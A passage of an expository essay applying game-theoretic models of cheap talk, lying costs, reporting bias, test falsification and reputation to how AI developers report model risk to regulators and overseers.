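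With no misreporting cost (c = 0), the understatement never shrinks. The developer understates the risk by the full 4, the overseer sees from its records that 4 is the right correction, and both carry on. A correction of 10 or zero would confirm itself in the same way. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) traces this idea to the philosopher David Lewis, whose example was the lanterns in Boston's Old North Church that told Paul Revere how the British were coming. One lantern could have meant "by sea" and two "by land", as long as Revere and the man hanging them both knew. An industry could similarly use "low risk" to mean moderate risk without confusing anyone except newcomers. Even a small misreporting cost is useful because it pulls words back towards their literal meaning.

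In the remaining case, the developer loses nothing by reporting falsely and wants the regulator to reach a lower estimate. It subtracts d from its reported risk in the first round, 2d in the second and 3d in the third. The regulator's corrections never catch up with the understatement, so exact figures no longer convey any information about the risk.

### What cheap talk can convey

A regulator who expects biased reports can still learn something from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a rational receiver can learn when false statements carry no penalty. Suppose a developer's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 below the true value.

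Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", and "low" at first means a risk below 0.5. The overseer's best estimates are 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". A developer at 0.55 would like an estimate of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it says "low". Other developers just above 0.5 do the same. "Low" then covers higher risks, so the overseer raises its estimate for that report.

This stops when the dividing line reaches 0.7. "Low" now leads to an estimate of 0.35 and "high" to one of 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which it says, and nobody else wants to switch. (Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher figure, which puts the line at 0.3.)

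A third message isn't possible because each range has to be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, here 0.4, as de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) explain in *Money talks?*. Three ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1, the length of the whole scale. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, so every developer says the same thing and the overseer learns nothing. Even with a smaller bias, the developer can convey only three grades of risk at 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

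In the example with a bias of 0.1, the overseer's typical error is about 0.29 without a message and 0.18 with the two messages. Both sides would be better off if the overseer learned the whole truth. They could also do worse, since there is always an equilibrium in which the developer's messages are unrelated to its risk and the overseer ignores them. Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on the most informative equilibrium, because both sides prefer it in examples like this one. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

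This makes vague verdicts such as "very low" easier to defend. If nobody can check what a developer believes, an overseer may be able to rely on a coarse word but not on a precise figure. Replacing "low" with "3.2%" wouldn't give the overseer any more information.

### When false reports cost something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) added a misreporting cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. Kartik's sender exaggerates upwards, while a developer reporting risk would understate it, so the direction of the results has to be reversed. The table applies Kartik's formulas to the same developer, with a bias of 0.1, w = 1 and c = 0.5.

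| True risk | Reported risk | Overseer's estimate | Estimate if false reports were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Nearly every developer understates its risk, but over most of the range the overseer can infer the true risk from the report. The riskiest developer tells the truth because it can't look any worse. Every other developer has to report a risk low enough that riskier developers would lose more than they gained by copying it. The understatement grows towards wd/c, here 0.2, as in the spiral.

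Reports can't go below zero, which then limits how far safe developers can understate their risk. In this example, all developers with a true risk below about 0.24 report zero, so the overseer can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that if telling the truth is the least burdensome option for every developer, some are always pooled in this way at the end of the scale, however burdensome a false report is.

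A very safe developer can't get an accurate risk estimate by reporting honestly. If its true risk is 0.05 and it reports 0.05, the overseer assumes it has understated its risk, as developers usually do, and estimates the true risk at about 0.25. The developer does better by reporting zero along with the others, which lowers the estimate to 0.12.

The overseer learns least from the most reassuring claims. How much this matters depends on the decision. If restrictions start at a risk of 0.4, the overseer can confuse 0.1 with 0.2 and still decide correctly. But it needs to tell them apart if it wants to reward the safest developers or find out what they do differently.

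A higher misreporting cost shrinks the pool and brings reports closer to the truth. With a very low cost, almost every developer claims to be perfectly safe. But even a moderate cost makes communication possible where cheap talk would fail. In Kartik's example, an uninformative outcome of this type requires a bias of at least c/w + 0.25. With c/w = 0.5, reports convey some information at any bias below 0.75, compared with 0.25 when there is no misreporting cost.

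The misreporting cost also affects whether the overseer should rely on the developer's reports or let the developer choose its own safeguards. If the developer chooses, the safeguards will suit a risk 0.1 lower than the true one. That error is smaller than the typical error of 0.18 under cheap talk, so without a misreporting cost the overseer would do better to delegate the decision. With the misreporting cost in the table, the typical error from relying on reports falls to about 0.03, which is clearly better than delegating. Kartik found that relying on reports is better than delegating for every bias once the cost is high enough.

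Kartik extends the model to let developers say nothing or give a range. The overseer assumes the worst, treating silence as the highest possible risk and "between 0.1 and 0.3" as 0.3, so developers gain nothing by being vague. As the misreporting cost rises without limit, the outcome approaches the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom found for evidence that nobody can fake.

### Reports with no floor, and credulous readers

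Safe developers pool at the bottom of the risk scale because the scale ends there. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied a scale with no end in the direction the sender prefers. They found an equilibrium in which a sophisticated reader can work out the truth exactly, however small the misreporting cost. Whether a risk scale has a floor depends partly on how developers express the risk. A score out of ten stops at zero, but a developer that reports the odds of a disaster can always report a lower figure, such as one in ten million instead of one in a million.

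They also considered readers who believe every report. Suppose a developer loses nothing by reporting falsely, a quarter of its readers are credulous, and it wants the average reader to believe that its risk is 1 lower than it is. It reports a risk 4 below the truth. The sophisticated readers add 4 back and get the true risk. The credulous ones are wrong by 4, so the average is wrong by 1. If only a tenth of readers were credulous, the developer would report a risk 10 below the truth. Teaching some readers to be sceptical therefore protects them but leaves those who are still credulous more deceived.

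Customers, investors and journalists also read public risk reports, so a developer may keep understating its risk to influence them even if a regulator sees through every report. It gains much less from understating if a single overseer makes the decision and the developer only suspects that this overseer may be credulous. If the chance of that is one in four, the developer again understates its risk by 4, but on average it ends up worse off than if it had told the truth and the overseer had known it was doing so.

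When every reader is sophisticated, a conflict of interest mostly hurts the developer that has it, so the developer should be glad to have outsiders assess its risks. If some readers are credulous, however, it may prefer to do the assessment itself. Kartik and colleagues make the same argument for requiring banks to separate their analysts from the staff who sell shares.

### Penalties for untruth and penalties for misleading

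Whether a statement misleads depends on how the listener adjusts it as well as on whether it is true. The late friend's "15" was false, but it didn't mislead a host who always adds ten. The lone honest developer told the truth, but the overseer's adjustment produced an estimate that is 2 too high.

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) give each of these failings its own penalty. In their model, an imperfect common reporting standard determines what counts as literally true. For an AI developer, the standard might be the score on a fixed test of dangerous knowledge. If some of the questions leaked into the training data, the score overstates the AI model's capability, and the developer knows this but the overseer doesn't.

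The developer gains from a lower estimate and pays two costs:

- for untruth, (c/2) × (its report − the report that the standard prescribes)²;
- for misleading, (e/2) × (the overseer's estimate − the developer's own belief)².

The overseer knows these incentives and draws the best conclusion it can. The table shows the results of their equations, assuming that the test's errors and the true risk each have a variance of 1, the developer knows its true risk, and it gains 1 for each unit it takes off the overseer's estimate.

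| Penalty for untruth (c) | Penalty for misleading (e) | Average understatement | Overseer's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

If the only penalty is for untrue reports, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the test score, and its report keeps all of the score's errors. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 reduces the amount subtracted, but the overseer learns nothing more because it could already add that amount back.

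A penalty for misleading gives the developer a reason to correct the score's errors, for instance by allowing for the leaked questions. This makes the report much more informative, so the overseer gives it more weight. Each unit the developer takes off the reported risk then lowers the overseer's estimate by more, so the developer takes off more. The penalty doesn't discourage this part of the understatement, because the overseer expects it and isn't misled.

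Raising the penalty for untruthful reports while the other penalty stays at 4 reduces the understatement from 0.81 to 0.15. It also makes the developer stick more closely to the flawed score, and the overseer's remaining uncertainty rises from 5% to 28%.

The two penalties therefore have opposite effects on both bias and information. If the penalty for untruth shrinks towards zero while the penalty for misleading stays in place, the overseer learns everything the developer knows, but the understatement and the burden it places on the developer grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that a sender in this position would probably refuse to report if it could. Among penalty schemes that convey nearly all the information, those that burden the sender least combine a very heavy penalty for misleading with a moderate one for untruth. The burden can be reduced almost to zero by adding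 a third element that penalizes a statement more when it is both untrue and misleading, and penalizes a falsehood less when it fools nobody.

For AI risk reports, this is an argument against rules that only require a developer to run prescribed tests and report the scores accurately. Reports written under such rules would be slanted very little by the developer, but they would have all the flaws of the tests. Developers often know about those flaws. Anthropic, for example, used a staff survey because its tests had become too easy. Developers would disclose more of what they know if the rules also penalised them for leaving the overseer with a false impression.

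There are three reasons to be careful with this advice. The overseer in the main model knows exactly how much the developer gains from a lower estimate. An overseer who doesn't know this can't tell how much to add back, and Bertomeu and Cheynel find in an extension that penalties for untruth can then make reports more informative too. The larger understatement would also deceive credulous readers. Finally, penalties for misleading are harder to apply than penalties for untruth, because somebody has to establish what the developer believed and what the overseer concluded, whereas anyone with the test records can check a score.

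The model is somewhat reassuring about the spiral. If the two sides keep adjusting to each other, they reach the same equilibrium whether the overseer starts by believing every report or ignoring them all. When the overseer ignores reports, developers have no reason to shade them, so the overseer soon finds that they are worth reading.

Many AI developers write their own standards, and an outsider may not know what a company requires for a given verdict. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who have a disincentive to depart from a private standard of this kind. A small disincentive can again let reports convey nearly everything the sender knows, but the reports are heavily distorted. When the two sides' interests are close enough, however, both prefer cheap talk to formal reports tied to the standard. In that case, an informal call between a developer and a government institute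 could be more useful than another scored template.

### Cheap talk in the laboratory

In experiments, people are more honest and more trusting than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. In the game in Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), the sender sees a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sends a message naming one or more of these numbers. The receiver then picks an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earns most when the action matches the number the sender saw, while the sender earns most when the action is higher than that number by d, which Cai and Wang set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In theory, senders can convey the exact number when d is 0.5, only which of two groups it belongs to when d is 1.2 or 2, and nothing when d is 4.

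Communication got worse as interests diverged, and average earnings were close to the predictions. But at d = 4, messages still carried information when the theory predicted they would carry none. After a message of "5", the true number averaged 3.25, compared with the 5 expected if the message carried no information. The message was true in 29% of these cases. In another 44%, the true number was 1, so the sender had named the action that would earn them the most. Receivers followed the messages more than the theory predicted, and 31 rounds of practice made no clear difference.

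Later experiments have found much the same. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of evidence gives little or no support to the prediction that senders divide the scale into ranges. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true number, so a receiver who subtracts a fixed amount can learn a good deal. This looks more like the early rounds of the spiral than Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium.

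Cai and Wang attribute this to people thinking only a step or two ahead. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. Slightly more sophisticated senders expected to be believed, so they named the action they wanted, and slightly more sophisticated receivers expected this and subtracted d. Each further step adds another d, as in the spiral with c = 0, but most people stop early. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these patterns.

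The other explanation is that people dislike lying, so c is above zero even when the experimenter sets no penalty. A meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues, cited in *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021), found that people take only about a quarter of what they could gain by lying. De Haan and colleagues let senders support their messages by publicly giving up some of their own money, but senders mostly relied on free messages, which again conveyed more than theory allows. Kartik's lying-cost model fitted best of the equilibrium models the researchers compared.

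Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their participants played a game in which theory predicts no communication, and also reported private information in a task with no opponent, where only a dislike of lying would keep them honest. In the game they worked in teams of two and exchanged opinions about how to play, so the researchers could see their reasoning. Honesty in the solo task poorly predicted honesty in the game. Senders also behaved no differently when they knew a round would count towards the receiver's pay, which suggests that kindness didn't explain their honesty either. Most senders who told the truth were making the best choice given what they expected receivers to do, but their expectations didn't match the equilibrium.

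That makes it less likely that the honesty seen in laboratories will carry over to risk reports. A dislike of lying might survive inside a company, but naive expectations probably won't last long among people who write such reports for a living. *Cheap Talk Games* reports similar evidence. Taiwanese participants were more truthful than theory predicts in the usual game with five possible numbers, but came closer to the equilibrium in a simpler version with three, presumably because it was easier to think through.

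Competition between senders may make exaggeration grow faster. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders write to the same receiver at the same time, with each sender's bias known only to that sender. The senders exaggerated from the start, and increasingly over the experiment, until communication broke down.

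## Why an overseer may do well to underweight reports

An overseer that knows how much a developer understates risk can add the same amount back. It can't do this when some developers understate risk more readily than others and it doesn't know which. One company may have more at stake in a launch, and another may have staff who are quicker to object to a false figure.

Suppose developer A's true risk is 6 and developer B's is 8. When the overseer gives reports full weight, A understates its risk by 1 and B by 3, so both report 5. The overseer knows that the average understatement is 2, so it estimates 7 for both, which is 1 too high for A and 1 too low for B.

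When the overseer gives the reports half weight, each developer takes off half as much, so the reports are now 5.5 and 6.5. If the overseer adds 4 to half of each report, its estimates are 6.75 and 7.25. Relying less on the reports therefore reduces both errors from 1 to 0.75.

From those reports, the overseer could even work out both true risks exactly, by doubling each report and subtracting 5. But developers who expected a weight of 2 would take off 2 and 6. A would then report 4 and B would report 2, so B would look safer even though it is the more dangerous developer.

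### Hidden motives in company accounts

The accounting scholars Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this problem in 2000 for managers who report earnings to the stock market. Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) sets out the model. A manager sees the company's earnings and adds a bias when reporting them. Each unit increase in the share price is worth x to the manager. Investors don't know x, which can be negative. The misreporting cost takes the same form as before, so the manager's best bias is bx/c, as it is for a developer that always wants a lower estimate.

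Investors know the average x, so they subtract the average bias. The variation in x remains in the report as noise. The weight that makes the best use of the report is

b = V/(V + N + (b/c)²X),

where V is the variance of the company's true value, N is the variance of the errors in the manager's own information, and X is the variance of the hidden motive. The weight appears on both sides because managers add more bias when investors rely on reports more. Exactly one weight solves the equation.

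Investors give a manager's report less weight when it is easier to bias or when they are less sure of the manager's motive. The average bias also falls when investors know less about motives, because they rely on the report less. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) makes the converse point that telling investors more about managers' incentives raises the bias. There is some evidence for the first step, that investors rely more on reports when they know more about incentives. After US rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about executive pay, share prices at the affected companies reacted more strongly to earnings reports.

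A rule that made AI developers disclose how much money depended on a launch could therefore help a careful overseer learn more from their reports. But the reports could also understate the risk by more on average, which would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

### The best weight to fix in advance

In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, investors make the best use of each report once they have it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, find that someone who could fix the weight on reports beforehand would get more accurate estimates by choosing a lower weight than those investors do.

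Applied to risk reports, the model has each developer report

r = θ − bγ,

where γ (gamma) is its hidden propensity to game, meaning how much it gains from a lower estimate relative to its misreporting cost. The overseer chooses the additive correction so that its estimates are right on average. If θ and γ are both measured from their averages, the error for a particular developer is

estimate − θ = −(1 − b)θ − b²γ.

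The first part arises because the overseer discounts real differences in risk along with the false ones. The second part contains b squared because the weight matters twice: it determines how much the developer shades, and then how far the shaded report moves the estimate. If θ and γ each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

Taking reports at face value gives an error of 1, all of it from gaming. Ignoring them gives the same error, because the overseer then has no information.

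An overseer that learns from experience will do better than either. It can compare old reports with what later turned out to be true and work out the weight they deserved. Reports written for a weight of b have a variance of 1 + b², of which 1 comes from real risk, so they deserve a weight of 1/(1 + b²). Reports written for an overseer that takes them at face value (b = 1) deserve 0.5. But once the overseer adopts 0.5, developers shade less and their reports deserve 0.8. At 0.8, developers shade more and their reports deserve 0.61. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68, where b(1 + b²) = 1. The expected squared error there is 0.318.

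The weight that minimises the error is about 0.59, which gives 0.289.

| Weight | Error from discounting real differences | Error from hidden gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores reports) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.37 | 0.397 | 0.019 | 0.416 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 (best fixed in advance) | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (where learning settles) | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
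| 0.74 | 0.067 | 0.303 | 0.370 |
| 1 (face value) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the reports the overseer gets at that weight, so lowering it slightly would do little harm if the reports stayed the same. But a lower weight also makes developers shade their reports less. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 makes the reports better by 0.060 and the overseer's use of them worse by 0.031.

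If developers write their reports expecting a weight of 0.59, the best weight to give those reports is about 0.74. An overseer that switched to 0.74 after receiving them would cut its error to 0.258. This would work only once, because developers who expected the switch would shade their reports for a weight of 0.74, and the error would rise to 0.370. The overseer therefore gains from choosing 0.59 only if developers believe it will keep to that weight even when a higher one would reduce its error.

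A regulator bound by law could make that promise more easily than an evaluator that publishes detailed reasons for each verdict, as METR does. The evaluator would probably struggle to defend giving a report less weight than its own reasoning supports. Underweighting also works only if the overseer has enough influence over the developer to change what it reports. Frankel and Kartik point out that one bank among many can't improve credit data by underusing it, and would only make worse loans than its competitors. If an AI developer writes one report for a dozen governments and its investors, a lower weight from one government will hardly change what the developer writes.

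### What this means for rules of thumb

A crude discount can produce a smaller error than careful inference. An overseer that calculates how much weight to give each report settles on 0.68. One that habitually uses any fixed weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 does better, because it never does the calculation that would lead it to trust the reports more.

But an overseer can easily give reports too little weight. An overseer that moved 37% of the way towards each report, as people did with neutral advice in the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, would have an error of 0.416 in this example, nearly a third higher than the careful overseer's. It would remove almost all the damage from gaming, but by ignoring much of the information in the reports. A weight of 0.37 would be right only if the propensity to game varied about two and a half times as much between developers as true risk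 does.

Commitment also helps fairly little in this example. It cuts the error by 9%, from 0.318 to 0.289, and the overseer would lose all of that gain if its additive correction were off by 0.17, on a scale where the standard deviation of true risk is 1. Most overseers should probably get the additive correction right before worrying about the exact weight.

How much the weight matters depends on how much developers' behavior varies. If the standard deviation of γ is 0.5 instead of 1, learning leads to a weight of 0.85 and an error of 0.152, and the best fixed weight, 0.77, only reduces the error to 0.141. If the standard deviation is 2, the two weights are 0.50 and 0.42, with errors of 0.50 and 0.46. Believing every report would then give an error of 4, four times the error from ignoring them all.

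### Several measures in one score

A developer's report usually contains several kinds of evidence. An overseer can rely more on the kinds that are hard to manipulate or that all developers manipulate to a similar degree. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that combining measures can also provide some of the commitment the overseer lacks.

In Ball's model, an intermediary sees all the measures, combines them by a published formula and passes on only the total. FICO does this with American credit records. For AI, a technical institute could combine a developer's test results and the developer's own risk assessment into one score for a minister. The minister can't later give the shaded parts more weight, because the score doesn't show them separately.

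The formula underweights some measures to discourage gaming and overweights others so that the minister still does best by believing the total. The underweighted measures tend to be those that some senders can distort much more easily than other senders can. They also tend to be the more informative ones, because senders game a measure more when it gets a lot of weight. The method needs at least two measures, since a simple weighted score based on only one would reveal that measure.

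Ball's running example has two equally informative measures, but senders' ability to distort the second varies twice as much. Without an intermediary, the weights are about 0.34 and 0.28. With the intermediary's best score, they are about 0.35 and 0.27. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives a squared error of 0.377 without the intermediary and 0.376 with it, so hiding the separate measures barely helps. An overseer that could commit to its own weights would reduce the error to about 0.375. The gain from hiding the measures could be larger in other cases, but an institute would have to weigh it against everything the minister could have learned from the full report.

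### Where the argument for a low weight weakens

The calculations assume that gaming is pure waste. A developer can also lower its reported risk by making its model safer, for example with effective safeguards. Giving reports little weight then discourages useful effort as well as shading, and Frankel and Kartik note that their result could reverse. If the overseer also cares about the resources developers spend on gaming, it has a reason to give reports even less weight.

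They also assume that risk and gaming are unrelated. It seems at least as likely that careless companies both build more dangerous models and understate risk more readily. Frankel and Kartik similarly suggest that online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In that case, the most dangerous developers understate their risk the most, so reports differ less than true risks do, and the overseer may need to magnify the differences. The best weight can exceed 1 if the link is strong and gaming varies little. It is still below the weight that learning would lead to, and in extreme cases committing to it takes the overseer from knowing almost nothing to knowing almost everything.

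Squared error penalizes an estimate that is 2 too low as much as one that is 2 too high, but most AI overseers would consider the low estimate worse. The model also covers only one report, so a developer has no reputation to protect.

Finally, the estimate is a linear function of the report, which makes the rule easy to state and check. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that other rules can usually do better. The most familiar alternative is a pass mark.

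### Strict tests and noisy tests

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) looks for the best test when the party seeking approval can secretly falsify the test's inputs. The main example is carmakers whose devices reduced emissions only during testing. An AI developer could similarly submit a weakened version of its model.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve models with a true risk of 10 or less. A developer gains 1 from approval and loses 0.25 for each unit it takes off its measured risk, so it will never take off more than 4. The regulator should set the pass mark at 6. Developers with risks between 6 and 10 then falsify their measured risk down to 6 and pass, while those above 10 don't gain enough from approval to do the same. Every decision is correct, as with the right additive correction under a threshold, but only because some safe developers falsify their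 results. An honest developer with a risk of 8 may fail. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to induce it.

If falsifying is cheaper, a stricter pass mark may not be enough. At 0.08 per unit on a scale from 0 to 20, a developer with a risk of 11 could fake a perfect score of 0 for 0.88, so even a pass mark of 0 wouldn't keep it out. The best test instead gives that developer a 12% chance of passing with an honest result, so it gains nothing by cheating and passes 12% of the time instead of always. The regulator would have to admit that it knowingly approves some dangerous models by lottery, which would be hard to defend in public. If falsifying costs nothing, no test is informative unless the regulator can detect falsification.

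Noise can also work as a trap. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, study researchers who search a dataset until they find a publishable pattern. In their example there are 1,140 possible explanations for an outcome, and someone who tries them all has more than a 70% chance of finding a wrong one that passes the usual test. They propose that statistical agencies publish slightly altered data and check findings against the original. People who try everything often pick up a pattern that exists only in the altered version, while experts testing one or two ideas rarely do. Similarly, if a developer runs a test in many ways and reports the most reassuring result, an evaluator could repeat the chosen method on questions withheld from the developer. But the trap eventually stops working if the agency has to keep releasing new versions of the same data.

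Committing to a lenient standard is sometimes better than committing to a strict one. *Testing under information manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2023) models a manager who gives job candidates a test with a somewhat random result. Candidates can put effort into looking fit for the job. If mainly unfit candidates do this, and most candidates are fit, the manager should commit to a lower pass mark than the evidence would justify afterwards. The pass mark is already low in this situation, and raising it would make unfit candidates try harder. Lowering it reduces their effort, which makes the test more informative. If most candidates are unfit, the manager should commit to a higher mark, which discourages unfit candidates from trying. If mainly fit candidates put in the effort, the manager should do the opposite in each case.

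An overseer that fears a catastrophe from a single wrong approval would have reason to commit to a strict standard, even if it expected nearly every AI model to be safe and mainly the developers of dangerous ones to game the tests. Those expectations might otherwise lead it to relax its standard, but in the paper's model, making a wrong approval more harmful has the same effect as making unfit candidates more common.

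## Repeated reports and reputation

AI developers usually report more than once. If a developer understates its risk in one report, overseers may not believe the next. The prospect of losing credibility can keep a developer honest even when a false report does it no direct harm.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a false report brings the developer a one-off gain of g, perhaps from an earlier launch. The overseer finds out the report was false before the next one and stops believing the developer, which then loses v, the value of credibility, in every later period. Credibility is valuable because, for example, it lets a developer with a safe model launch without waiting for the overseer to run its own tests.

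The developer cares somewhat less about later periods than about the present. Its discount factor, δ (delta), is how much a unit in the next period is worth to it now. (The term has nothing to do with the overseer's discount.) A false report therefore costs it

v × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = vδ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays if this is at least g, which works out as

δ ≥ g/(g + v).

With g = 3 and v = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.75. A developer with a δ of 0.8 would gain 3 now by misreporting but lose 4 in later periods, so it tells the truth.

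The overseer might instead add a correction to every report, whoever wrote it. Honest developers would then look riskier than they are. If this halved the value of credibility, the bar would rise from 0.75 to 3/3.5, or about 0.86, and the developer at 0.8 would start to lie. Giving reports less weight might do less harm, since it weakens the effect of lies as well as true reports. If it halved both g and v, the bar would stay at 0.75.

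Strictly, v is the difference between how the overseer treats a developer with a clean record and how it treats one it has caught. If the overseer ignores track records when it discounts reports, v is zero and reputation gives no developer a reason to be honest. Reducing the discount for developers with good records gives them that reason. If the overseer halved the value of credibility only for a developer's first two reports, the developer at 0.8 would lose 3.6 by lying in the first one. It would lose only 2 if the halving were permanent.

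Honest reporting can require surprisingly little patience. In the earlier cheap-talk example, risk runs from 0 to 1 and the developer wants an estimate 0.1 below the truth. If losses grow with the square of the error, a successful lie reduces the developer's loss by at most 0.01, but having all its later reports ignored would increase its loss by about 0.083 a period. The developer would therefore tell the truth at any δ above about 0.11. If the overseer instead went back to distinguishing only "low" from "high", the threshold would still be only about 0.24. So impatience probably isn't the main obstacle to honesty.

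The chance of detection matters more. If a misreport has only a one in ten chance of coming to light, through an audit, a leak or an accident, the bar in the first example rises from 0.75 to 0.97. Delay also raises the bar. If lies take three reports to surface, the developer can lie in all three, and the bar rises from 0.75 to 0.91.

Future reports also have to keep mattering to the developer as much as they did before. If everyone knows which report is the last, the developer has no reason to be honest in it, and the overseer won't believe it. The developer then has no credibility to protect in the report before that, and so on back to the first.

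### Whether the overseer would stop listening

The calculation assumes that the overseer would ignore a developer it had caught. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt this. They compare the threat to a parent's warning to a child that nobody will believe a liar again. The parent doesn't want to carry out the threat, because both parent and child would be worse off.

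They therefore consider only agreements in which the two sides would never both prefer to drop a punishment and go back to cooperating. Under that restriction, the listener can't get close to its preferred outcome, which is to learn everything and act only on its own preferences. In the best agreement it can get, the expert may tell the truth while the listener acts on a compromise between their preferences. For example, an overseer might treat a truthfully reported risk of 0.60 as 0.57 in return for candour. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, the listener does worse as the expert becomes more biased.

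The punishments also differ. In the simplest version of the model, an expert caught lying has to keep telling the truth, while the listener sometimes chooses whatever the expert likes least. This threat is easier to believe because the listener still gets the expert's information.

Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the listener has no other source of information, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, where the minister depends on one civil servant. An AI overseer that can run its own tests loses less by ignoring a developer, so its threat to do so is presumably more credible.

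People in experiments do punish bad advice. In Cooper, Hamman and Weber's *Fool Me Once* (2020), an adviser with private information about an investment recommended for or against it to the same five investors in each of 20 rounds. The investment's quality ranged from 0 to 5, and investors could profit only at 3 or above, but the adviser also profited at 1 and 2 if everyone invested. With perfect information, an adviser would gain 8 by exploiting one such round and lose an average of 4 in each later round if the investors gave up on investing, so the adviser would need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to prefer honesty.

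Advisers mostly avoided recommending an investment when it was certain to hurt the investors. After bad advice, investors became significantly less likely to follow the next recommendation. Computerised advisers that recommended investing whenever it was in the adviser's interest earned no more than human advisers. When advisers moved to new groups that could see their histories, the new investors were more wary of those who had given more bad advice. But investors in this experiment learned the investment's true quality after every round, whereas AI overseers seldom learn the true risk.

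### Building credit and spending it

A good reporting record is less reassuring if a dishonest developer would also have built one. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an informant with uncertain motives. The informant becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so an opponent can behave like a friend for years. Sobel describes when the opponent gains by exploiting that trust.

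*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) illustrates this with a five-round example that follows a model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. The example concerns a board choosing someone for a post, but the numbers carry over to risk reports. In each round the overseer either relies on the developer's report or carries out its own review. Relying on the report is worth 1 to the overseer if the report is honest and 0 if not, while a review is always worth 0.5. A third of developers are always honest. The rest are opportunists, which gain 1 from each dishonest report and 2 whenever the overseer relies on them.

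In a single round, the overseer would do its own review, because a one in three chance of an honest report is too low to rely on. Over five rounds, it relies on the developer in the first four. Opportunistic developers report honestly for three rounds, lie half the time in the fourth and always lie in the fifth. If the fourth report was honest, the overseer relies on the fifth half the time. Otherwise it does its own review.

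The overseer benefits from this, expecting a total of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 if it always did its own review. But it learns nothing about which kind of developer it faces from three honest reports in a row, because both kinds send them. It still puts the chance that the developer is always honest at one in three. Only an honest fourth report raises that to one in two.

The stakes are the same in every round of this example. If one report matters far more than the others, a developer has the most reason to lie in that one, even if it loses its reputation. A developer with a δ of 0.9 loses 9 in later periods if it loses credibility, so it will lie for a gain of 30 but not for a gain of 3.

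A developer making its last report before a decisive release may expect the new model to put it so far ahead that it will hardly need the overseer's trust afterwards. In that case, g rises and v falls at the same time. A dozen accurate reports on weaker models would then be weak evidence that this one was accurate. The company needn't have planned any deception, since it may have been honest until then simply because honesty was in its interest.

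Gradually growing stakes help for a while because they make the future more important. If g and v both grow by 20% a period, a developer with a δ of 0.7 behaves as if its δ were 0.84, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) let the two sides choose how the stakes develop. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the two sides should start with small stakes. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the initial stakes should be and the faster they should grow.

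In that model, the listener's motives are in doubt. The AI equivalent is a developer that doesn't know whether a regulator will use a candid report against it, and so starts with less sensitive disclosures. The stakes of developers' reports probably grow without anyone arranging it, since new models tend to be more capable than old ones. But that growth has to stop at some point, and the temptation to misreport is then greatest when the developer's reputation has the least future value.

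### Developers that mind lying to different degrees

Some companies fall between the always-honest developer and the opportunist. They dislike lying but would do it if they gained enough. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a patient sender whose lying cost is known only to itself. Each receiver can compare the sender's past messages with what turned out to be true.

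Suppose 30% of models are safe, the overseer wants to approve only those, and approval is worth 1 to the developer. Lying reduces the payoff by 0.2 for some developers and 0.8 for others, so both types would lie about an unsafe model if the overseer believed every report. A developer that always tells the truth gets approval 30% of the time and earns an average of 0.30 per period. If the overseer knew how much lying reduced a developer's payoff, no mix of truth and lies could earn that developer more than this in the long run.

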